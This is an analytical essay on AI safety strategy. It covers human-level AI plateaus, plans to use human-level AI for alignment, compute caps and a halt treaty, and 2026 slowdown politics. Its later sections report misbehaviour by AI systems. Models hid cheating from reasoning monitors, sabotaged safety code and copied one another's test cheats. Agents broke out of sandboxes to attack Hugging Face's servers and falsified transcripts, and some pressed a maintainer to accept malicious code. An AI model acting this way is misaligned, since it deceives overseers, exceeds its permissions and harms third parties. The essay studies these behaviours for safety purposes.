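AI research could become harder to speed up even if researchers still have plenty of ideas. An experiment that uses 10,000 chips for a month still takes a month if the researcher is an AI. More researchers can propose more experiments, but they have to share the same chips. Lifland and Kokotajlo expected training compute and companies' human workforces to grow more slowly, which would reduce progress unless automation made up for it. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted METR's details of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check this finding either.

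Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* argues that AI can improve more easily within the human range than beyond it, because models can train on what people have already done. Beyond that range, they need some other way to tell better work from worse. Proof checkers and games provide one, which may be why AI has advanced furthest in mathematics and chess. In medicine or politics, it may take years to find out which work was better.

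Astral Codex Ten adds that uneven abilities could hold AI back, because true genius requires doing many things well. On this view, AI could match experts in many fields for years before it became superintelligent. Astral Codex Ten sets a high bar for superintelligence, which it defines as AI that could produce a century's worth of technological progress in one year if it controlled laboratories and factories.

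None of these obstacles would necessarily hold AI at human level forever. Researchers could build more chips, collect data from experiments and correct weaknesses one at a time. A period of five or ten years is therefore more plausible than a permanent plateau, unless governments impose a halt. AI could also overcome the obstacles in one field but not in others, and if that field is AI research, the remaining obstacles might not hold it back for long.

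### Would a few years at human level make superintelligence safer?

Critics of MIRI argue that even a few years with human-level systems would change how superintelligence arrives. By then, governments and companies would have seen what such systems do, researchers would have tested safety methods on them, and the systems could help with that research. One critic guessed that a three-year period would make takeover about a third as likely. MIRI's defenders doubt that anyone can predict what this period will be like well enough to rely on it.

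They also argue that slow progress would not remove the central difficulty. At some point, people must rely on AI that could defeat them, after testing their methods only on AI that could not. If 24 relevant things change between those two situations, researchers might notice 12 of them early and correctly predict another six, but any of the remaining six could be fatal.

The critics accept that the first serious test cannot be repeated, but not that it will probably fail. A crash test is good evidence about a car because the cars on the road are nearly identical to the one tested. They argue that if each generation of AI differs only slightly from the last, and safety methods have worked on several generations in a row, those methods will probably work on the next.

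This reply is convincing for ordinary faults, such as a tendency to cheat on tests, which researchers can observe and correct, but much less so for an AI that hides its aims. Like Karnofsky's hostile copies, such an AI would behave well for as long as it expected to lose, so researchers would learn little from years of good behaviour about what it would do once it could win. The critics accept this exception. The value of a longer period therefore depends on whether researchers can learn to detect hidden aims before AI becomes that powerful.

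## Proposals to use human-level AI for safety work, or to stop there

Two plans assume that people can keep roughly human-level AI safe. In the first, people use that AI to do the research and security work they need before anyone builds something stronger. In the second, people stop at about that level, for decades or for good.

### A plan that relies on human-level AI

In 2023, Karnofsky described how people might avoid an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety grew no larger or more influential and made no surprising discoveries. Under those conditions, he put the chance of avoiding a takeover above 10 percent.

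| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Developers train AI of about human ability that does what they intend | Training seldom rewards deception, and the AI forms no great ambitions of its own |
| Aligned copies greatly outnumber misaligned ones | Alignment at this level is cheap |
| The copies work on alignment research, security and monitoring | People get honest work from them before much stronger AI arrives |
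| This work produces a breakthrough | One success is enough to change what developers or governments do |
| Aligned AI helps people keep misaligned AI rare | A few misaligned systems cannot do irreparable harm |

The safety breakthrough might be a cheap alignment method that also works on stronger systems, or a demonstration of danger so clear that governments enforce safety standards. AI might also fix security holes so well that people could contain even very capable systems. Copies of the same AI could speed up research on stronger AI, but Karnofsky thinks safety research would not have to keep pace with it for long, because one such breakthrough might be enough.

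The first assumption looks weaker than it did in 2023. At that time, language models learned mostly by predicting human writing, with a little reinforcement learning (training that rewards good results) at the end. Karnofsky thought this was favourable because a model would absorb ordinary human ideas about being helpful and have few chances to earn rewards by deceiving people. He guessed that training would depend more on results over time, and it has. Scher and colleagues point out that reasoning models especially tend to reward hack and lie to users, despite their developers' efforts.

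Karnofsky also suggested countermeasures that require no new insights. Developers could train "watchdog" AIs to make the best case that another AI is dangerous, while people check a random sample of their arguments in depth. They could look for situations in which a model misbehaves and train it to behave better in them. He compares these measures, any of which might fail, to a bed net with holes, which may still prevent malaria.

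He sees three main ways the plan could go wrong. AI might pass human level too quickly, even human-level AI might develop harmful ambitions, or a few misaligned systems might cause a catastrophe despite being outnumbered. He considers each less than 50 percent likely. But if the three were independent and each had a 40 percent chance, the chance of avoiding them all would be about 22 percent. Those odds are consistent with his modest claim, but they are a poor reason to rely on the plan if a safer one exists.

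### Can people trust AI's alignment research?

Some AI companies have pursued a similar plan. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI had a team to automate alignment research but later disbanded it, and Anthropic has a team with the same focus. Christiano told Patel that fixing reward hacking and building better graders, which score a model's work during training, should help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find a solution while it is rapidly improving itself.

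Scher and colleagues see a dilemma in using human-level AI for safety work. The first human-level systems may be too weak to solve the alignment problem quickly, while stronger ones would be more dangerous if they were misaligned. People would also need the early systems to be aligned, or some way to get useful work out of systems they don't trust.

As in mathematics, AI will probably help most with safety work where people can check the answers. A researcher can ask a model a question to check an AI's claim that the question makes the model misbehave. But if the claim is that a new training method will prevent hidden aims in a model stronger than any yet built, nobody can fully test it before that model exists.

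Small mistakes could also add up. Suppose the safety of a new model depends on 50 research results, each with a 98 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 50 are right is about 36 percent, or about 60 percent if reviewers correct half the errors. Deliberate errors would be worse, because an AI that wanted its successor to share its aims would put them where reviewers were least likely to look.

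In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) compares this plan to a fern that gets a first-grader to look after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who does the same for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Each handover might seem to work, but General Motors will not end up doing what the fern wants. The comparison is a little unfair because people, unlike the fern, can test each generation of AI. It fits the later handovers better, when people no longer understand the work.

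*Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, proposes relying on mathematical proof instead of trust. Developers could build a program along with a proof that, for example, a person can shut it down. AI's recent success in mathematics makes this more practical than it was in 2025. But someone still has to define exactly what "can shut it down" means for a system that may run on thousands of machines and may persuade people not to shut it down.

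### Why a gentle transition might still end badly

In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, the author guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years after even a smooth transition to superintelligence. The essay assumes that experiments on near-human AI are fairly informative, that superintelligent systems are somewhat kind, and that good defences stop any system that tries to race ahead. An agreement protects the Earth at first, but nobody fully solves alignment and no single authority is in charge.

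The argument is based on natural selection. Digital minds are easy to copy and alter, and those that try hardest to expand will make up a growing share of the total. If they start as 0.1 percent of all AI copies and their numbers grow by 50 percent a year relative to the rest, they become the majority after about 17 years. At 10 percent a year, it takes about 72 years. This may harm nobody while the solar system has unused resources. Once those run out, lineages that don't use resources to protect slower and weaker beings have an advantage over those that do.

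The AIs might foresee this and agree to prevent it. The author accepts that this would solve the problem, but thinks the AIs would have to act early, because fast digital minds could go through as much change in a year as people do in centuries. One reader replied that nobody watching the first industrial steam engines in 1712 could have planned for everything that followed, and that trying to do so for AI might make things worse. This objection is a good reason to distrust the dates, and the author admits to being very uncertain. But the objection does not refute the argument about selection, and selection could also act, more slowly, on competing copies of human-level AI.

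### Aguirre's limits on AI

Aguirre proposes avoiding these problems by not building the stronger systems. He thinks the worst dangers arise when AI combines autonomy (acting without supervision), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (doing them well). AI with all three, at or above the level of the most capable people, could replace people entirely. He calls this full artificial general intelligence, or AGI.

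| Autonomous | General | Highly intelligent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | A program that bids in auctions |
| No | Yes | No | A small language model |
| No | No | Yes | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| Yes | No | Yes | A self-driving car |
| Yes | Yes | No | A trustworthy but limited personal assistant |
| No | Yes | Yes | An "oracle" that answers questions but does not act |
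| Yes | Yes | Yes | Full AGI, which Aguirre would prohibit |

Aguirre admits that it may be hard to stay on the safe side of this line, because a very general and intelligent system may be easy to make autonomous. A user might only have to connect an oracle to some tools and tell it to carry out its own advice.

He would discourage the dangerous combination through strict liability, which would make developers pay for any harm their system caused, even if they had been careful. In some cases, executives would be personally liable. Developers could avoid the stricter rules by showing that their system is weak, narrow or passive, or that people can reliably control it.

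Governments would also cap computing. No AI output could depend on more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no AI system could run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre chose to limit computing because only a few companies make advanced AI chips, and the chips can help enforce the rules. For example, a chip could stop working unless it regularly received a new licence. Regulators could also locate a chip by timing its replies. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within a millisecond is at most 150 kilometres away.

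### A treaty to halt AI development

The treaty that Scher and colleagues proposed in November 2025 is much stricter. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in early 2025, had already used about four times the treaty's upper limit. People could continue to use existing models.

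The United States and China would lead the coalition. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. Since governments would not trust each other to comply, the treaty relies on several kinds of verification:

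- Intelligence agencies and police would find existing AI chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers, and officials would track new chips from the factory.
- Owners could keep more than 16 H100-equivalent chips together only in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.
- Inspectors would have physical access to these facilities and would check that permitted training used only approved methods.
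- Governments would interview AI researchers to detect banned research. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do it.

Violators would face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If these failed, members could take other action to disrupt the project.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the ban on research is controversial, but a limit on computing alone would soon stop working. Sixteen unmonitored chips, each running at about 10^15 FLOP per second, would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given ability threefold each year. After one year of such progress, the 16 chips could train an equally capable model in eight months, and after three years in about four weeks. A single discovery can also reduce the computing needed suddenly, as the transformer,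 the design behind modern language models, did by about sevenfold.

### The push for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026, leaders of the main American AI companies publicly supported slowing down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI was speeding up its own development and that a group of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of that time to learn about dangerous ones would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk. He wanted companies to let in outside inspectors, democratic countries to agree on limits, and their governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

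Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed agreement with Amodei's essay the day he published it. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that four chatbot subscribers sued the companies six days later. The subscribers argue that rivals break antitrust law and give customers less for their money when they agree to progress more slowly than competition would make them. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said companies didn't need to wait for one. The subscribers' lead lawyer also warned that AI could kill everyone, but objected to private companies controlling safety through agreements among themselves. Even if the suit fails, it gives companies a reason to avoid the detailed discussions that a coordinated slowdown would require.

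On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of leading AI companies supported the bill but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

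The White House preferred to let companies continue. President Trump met technology leaders there on September 29. Basu (2026) summarised the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) also rejected a full halt as "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because AI could do great good. He proposed a law requiring companies to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to improve its successors. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

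Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that these measures would gain little time. He estimates that AI able to fully automate AI research would arrive about two months later with the 60- to 90-day wait, and about two weeks later with the 14-day wait. The six-week training delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days because research would continue, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are very uncertain, and the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, failed to foresee how much AI research would speed up in 2026. But a company that delays one training run by six weeks while continuing its research probably does lose much less than six weeks.

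### Whether to pause now

Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) discussed the timing of a pause with Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo and with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about how likely AI is to improve itself beyond every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 percent. Erdil puts it at 10 to 20 percent and thinks it is too early to pause. One argument for waiting is that a pause could be hard to sustain while people still don't understand what is at stake. But both think that even Erdil's odds justify a serious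 plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it will need a treaty. Governments could start preparing to track chips before deciding whose estimate is right.

A single company could also act without a treaty. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests that a leading developer stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume if its rivals do not follow. The developer could define the pause to suit its own teams, which would be much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors. It would be hard to tell whether rivals were really following, however, and Irving notes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence.

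### Could a halt last?

Rivalry would create constant pressure to end a halt. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?* points out that whenever someone proposes stopping, others answer that a competitor will rush ahead. A country that thought it was losing the race might attack the leader's chip factories or data centres. A treaty would reduce this fear only if each side could verify that the other was complying.

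Better technology would also make a halt harder to enforce. Aguirre concedes that as chips improve, a fixed limit on computing will apply to ever smaller clusters, and perhaps eventually to single chips. If algorithms improved threefold a year, his training cap would have to fall from 10^27 FLOP to about 4 × 10^24 in five years, and to less than 2 × 10^22 in ten, to keep AI at the same level of ability. The treaty's ban on research would slow this process, but discoveries made in secret are much harder to detect than secret data centres.

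At a conference in November, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models. The entrepreneur Max Hodak replied that a training ban would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). That is an exaggeration while such training takes thousands of specialised chips, but it will become more accurate as that number falls. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the treaty's powers, but they think the current path is worse because it could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence.

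The treaty also depends on stopping before AI can do much of AI research. Scher and colleagues argue that after that point, governments would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would take more invasive monitoring. METR's finding that AI has helped double the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests that developers are close to this point or have already passed it.

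Others worry that a halt would never end. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) considers this unlikely because people would not forget a technology with such great benefits. She compares the worry to that of someone on fire who refuses water for fear of never getting warm again. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had spent years successfully solving alignment problems and governments could prevent misuse. This could take decades, and an official whose power depends on the halt might never agree that the conditions had been met.

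### Dangers that a halt would not remove

Stopping at human level would still allow a very large number of AI copies. If each copy used 10^14 FLOP per second, as Karnofsky assumed, Aguirre's speed limit would let one system run a million of them. Other companies could run as many again. The caps would slow a population of hostile copies and keep each one from becoming much smarter, but they would not prevent such a population from existing.

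A halt also could not recall the open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Aguirre would strictly limit what developers may publish in future, which would reduce misuse but leave fewer people in control of the best systems. He hopes to spread the benefits of these systems through public ownership and through AI assistants legally required to put their users first. Neither measure would stop a head of government from replacing soldiers and officials with obedient AI systems.

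People could still lose their jobs and influence after a halt. Suppose AI can do a bookkeeper's whole job for $240,000 a year when the halt begins. Even if algorithms stopped improving, hardware that became 1.3 times cheaper each year would bring the cost below a $60,000 salary in a little over five years. Keep The Future Human expects a large loss of jobs even without AGI, and recommends some form of universal income or assets. The chapter concludes that people can probably manage the remaining dangers as long as AI stays about as powerful as the best systems of early 2025, but today's best systems are already far more capable.

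Scher and colleagues argue that a halt would reduce unemployment and misuse as well as the risk from superintelligence. That would be true if the halt came before AI could do most jobs or help an amateur make a pathogen. A later halt would still protect people from superintelligence, but not from the dangers that human-level AI already posed.

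## Whether AI systems do what people intend: tests and incidents

If AI development stopped at human level, people would still rely on the AI they already had, and they would rely on it even more if they used it for safety work. The writers discussed so far disagree about whether ordinary training produces systems that people can trust with real authority, such as control over a bank's payments or a laboratory's research. Karnofsky fears that it will not unless developers take special care. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a dangerous system to fail at minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that obeys its owners too well, which assumes that developers can make it obedient. Until about 2025 this dispute was mostly about hypothetical systems, but experiments and serious incidents now provide evidence.

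### Rewarding what looks good

The best-known argument for distrust dates from 2022, when Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures*, imagined a company called Magma that trains a model called Alex. Her story runs as follows:

1. Magma trains Alex on many kinds of task and reinforces whatever behaviour human judges score highly.
2. Alex becomes a good planner and learns a lot about how its own training works.
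3. Judges make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores higher by hiding a fault or flattering people than by being honest. Training therefore teaches it to look good.
4. Magma puts many copies of Alex to work on science and technology, and people understand less and less of what the copies do.
5. Once the copies could win, seizing control would serve almost any aim they had. If they wanted high scores, for example, they could award the scores themselves.

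If people caught an early attempt and penalised it, Alex might only learn to be more patient. Cotra assumed that companies race ahead, that this kind of training is enough to produce AI that does advanced science, and that companies take only basic precautions against a takeover. She chose the assumptions about racing and precautions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. The third step requires only that judges can make mistakes, while the last requires much more, because Alex must have aims beyond its current task.

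Karnofsky's *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, on Cold Takes, describes a scenario in which fixes seem to work. Early customer-service AIs give false information, so companies penalise this and it becomes rarer. Later, more capable AIs fake data to make their algorithms look better, or steal money when told to make a profit. Companies penalise that too, and recorded incidents fall again. But the training may have taught the AIs only to avoid stealing when people would find out. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean because he was so good at hiding his doping.

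Suppose an AI cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and reviewers catch half the cases, so they record 50. After more training, they record five. The company would have the same records whether the AI now cheats ten times and reviewers still catch half, or it still cheats 100 times but has learned to hide it well enough that they catch only one case in twenty.

Researchers have since seen a small version of this. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues that used a monitor to check models' written reasoning for cheating. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the models kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it. This result supports Karnofsky's account of how a repair can fail, but it does not show that the models had formed long-term plans, because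 they were hiding only how they did the task at hand.

### Cheating that spreads to other behaviour

Reward hacking would be a minor problem if models that cheated on programming tests behaved well otherwise. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such a model does. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on real programming tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat makes the program quit early in a way that the testing software counts as a pass, even though the program doesn't work.

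The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained. When the researchers had it work on code for a safety research project, it tried about 12 percent of the time to sabotage the code in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect. Ordinary safety training based on human ratings made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Much as in Karnofsky's story, the training fixed the model's behavior only in the kind of situation it covered.

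Adding one line to the training instructions, which told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, prevented most of the wider damage. The model still cheated, but its other behaviour did not get so much worse. The researchers think a model learns from human writing that cheating goes together with other bad conduct, so training it to cheat pushes it towards all of that conduct, and telling it that cheating is allowed breaks the association.

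A simple measure that works is worth having, even if it depends on how someone words a prompt. *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), a commentary on the work, is therefore too harsh in objecting that such a fix is no fix. But the measure leaves the cheating in place, and the explanation for why it works is still a hypothesis. The researchers also picked tasks they knew to be vulnerable and supplied the cheats, so their experiment shows that realistic training can have this effect, but not how often it does.

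### Agents that copy one another

In a November 2026 study, Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, examined whether cheating also spreads from one agent to another. He ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and registered the design and predictions of each in advance. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that a correct program would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not do the task. Agents in teams could also open a shared record of their teammates' work. In most versions, the record labelled programs that passed the tests "accepted".

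The table shows results from several of the experiments, all with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed, and nearly always rejected | 34% |
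| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat without a label and the same warning | 20% |

Agents seem to take acceptance as permission to cheat. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated after reading that code which passed the tests would count as accepted, although they had no example to copy. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a comparison group that did not read that sentence. But agents also copied cheats that the record marked as rejected, so they apparently learn the method from a bad example even when it comes with disapproval.

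The habit carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent versus 32 percent. Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. On the first problem, the share of cheaters rose from 11 to 30 percent in three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but only to 12 percent when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so how far cheating spreads depends heavily on the task.

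Models also differ in how readily they copy cheating. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. This is good evidence that a model can resist bad examples, though not that Claude models always do. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

About 80 percent of Vaid's agents ran on one model, every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and he planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Agents have also started such a cascade without a planted cheat. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, one agent in a group working on mathematics found that it could make an unproven conjecture trivially true by redefining a theorem's symbols. The platform saved every accepted proof in a shared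 library, where other agents looked for good techniques. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

A developer that tests agents only one at a time would miss this behaviour. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before anything wrong is recorded as accepted.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It ran them as agents on isolated computers and intended each to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet, then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran programs on dozens of its servers and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Within days, agents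 had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the most detailed outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied about 1,300 transcripts. Roughly 1,200 agents left more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, accounted for about 5 percent.

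The agents were trying to cheat on their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Many were impossible. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers anyway, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

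Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Others left the board, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

The incident is strong evidence for the early part of Cotra's argument. OpenAI found that attempts at complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training then reinforced them. The incident is much weaker evidence for the later part, in which AI hides its aims and waits, because these agents left tens of thousands of messages where staff could find them. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, but in the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not people.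 This is only mildly reassuring, because a person checking the agents' work would have read the same falsified entries. At least one agent also submitted harmful code to Hugging Face under an innocent description.

In this incident, agents with different tasks divided up the work, and some risked failing their own task so that the others could learn about the scorer. Karnofsky fears what a coordinated population of AIs could do, and the incident also weakens the objection that copies trained to get their own high scores would be rivals. OpenAI believes this cooperation began with training in which agents learn to work together. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, cautions that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so it is unclear how much the agents corrupted one another. Vaid's experiments are better evidence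 on that point because he controlled what each agent saw.

OpenAI had not applied many of the safeguards it uses for customers in the test. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. It also found that its system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One of its teams had noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related outage in July did not know what those signs meant.

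The attack gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support, since ordinary controls would probably have stopped it without any advance in alignment. But it also counts against their expectation that companies will use such controls because failures are bad for business. OpenAI had the controls and strong reasons to use them, but left them off in a test of hacking ability.

The outside investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol analysed most of them, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them about what other copies of itself had done.

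### Incidents that came to light late

Anthropic's Mythos 5 has behaved similarly to OpenAI's agents. Anderson describes a test at AISI in which the model pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model also used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs.

OpenAI has published the most cases. In September 2026 it released six, all from training or testing. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*, they included attempts to conceal mistakes, invent data and act without permission. OpenAI said the industry had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". By October 16 it had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the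 latest four involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not hear about it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay may matter more than the damage, because a government that does not know about a breach cannot check what else the agent reached or warn the people whose records it holds.

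In another case, agents took over a German-language coding wiki and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, starting in mid-May. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* says OpenAI chose not to disclose this because it resembled cases the company had already shared. That is a poor reason, because if companies report only new kinds of failure, nobody outside can tell whether the old kinds are becoming rarer.

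For the same reason, 19 cases are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave. OpenAI runs a vast number of agents and has not said how many runs it searched. The total also rises when a company searches harder or discloses more, both of which are good. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a database that leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, warns that much more severe incidents may exist that companies missed or did not report.

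Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly say that these systems failed early, while the harm was still small. But early failures protect people only if someone notices them and then withholds authority from the system, and in several of these cases nobody did so for weeks or months.

### Better results from models that suspect a test

Results on some tests have improved quickly. Anthropic places its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and records whether they use credentials or files from outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in 39 percent of scenarios and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. The rate for Opus 5.5 was 3.3 percent.

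The rate fell more than twelvefold between versions of one model family, which suggests that developers can reduce this fault through training once they measure it. The remaining rate would be high for a system with real authority. An agent that faced ten such temptations a day would give in about twice a week, although temptations this strong are presumably rarer in ordinary work.

The improvement may not carry over to real use. Suspicion of being in a test appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models, and Anthropic says this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) had already warned in February's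 International AI Safety Report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests could miss dangerous abilities.

If a developer runs 1,000 scenarios and the model says it suspects a test in 960, only 40 show how it behaves when it voices no suspicion. Even if it behaved perfectly in all 40, its true rate of misbehaviour in such situations could still be as high as about 7 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 without writing it down.

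A model that suspects it is being tested may still be behaving as it normally would, just as a person who knows an inspector is present may be honest all the time. Suspicion does not guarantee good behaviour either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were taking a test and misbehaved because of it, trying to satisfy a scorer that they thought would consider how their transcripts looked. If models do what they think a test rewards, they may cheat on a hacking test and behave well on an alignment test, and neither result would show how they behave when they think nobody is grading them.

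### How good the evidence is

Experiments on loss of control vary a great deal in quality. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape control. Three of the authors independently rated each study on three questions and settled disagreements by majority vote:

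- Does the test measure the property it claims to measure? A model may appear to deceive when it is only repeating a pattern from its training data.
- Does the test cover the whole property, or only a narrow part?
- Would the result hold outside the laboratory?

A study that failed any question counted as speculative. If its marks mostly called for caution, it could make a property only "weakly" plausible or implausible, depending on its findings.

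| Property | Judgement |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, learning the wrong goal, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Copying itself without help | Speculative, because two studies disagree |
| Awareness of its own situation | Weakly implausible |

Overall, Uuk and colleagues judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event. No study did well on the question about the world outside the laboratory. Perhaps none can for the most dangerous abilities, because a responsible researcher would not let an AI system try to spread across the real internet. The review may also overrate the evidence, since influential studies tend to have striking results.

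The review appeared in October 2026 but covers only models available up to mid-2025, and later events have made some of its judgements out of date. It found no confirmation that reward hacking arises under natural conditions. Since then, reward hacking in one company's ordinary tests has led to the Hugging Face attack, which reached another company's real servers. The review's low rating for situational awareness also looks out of date now that a model can suspect it is being tested in 96 percent of cases, although such suspicion is only part of situational awareness.

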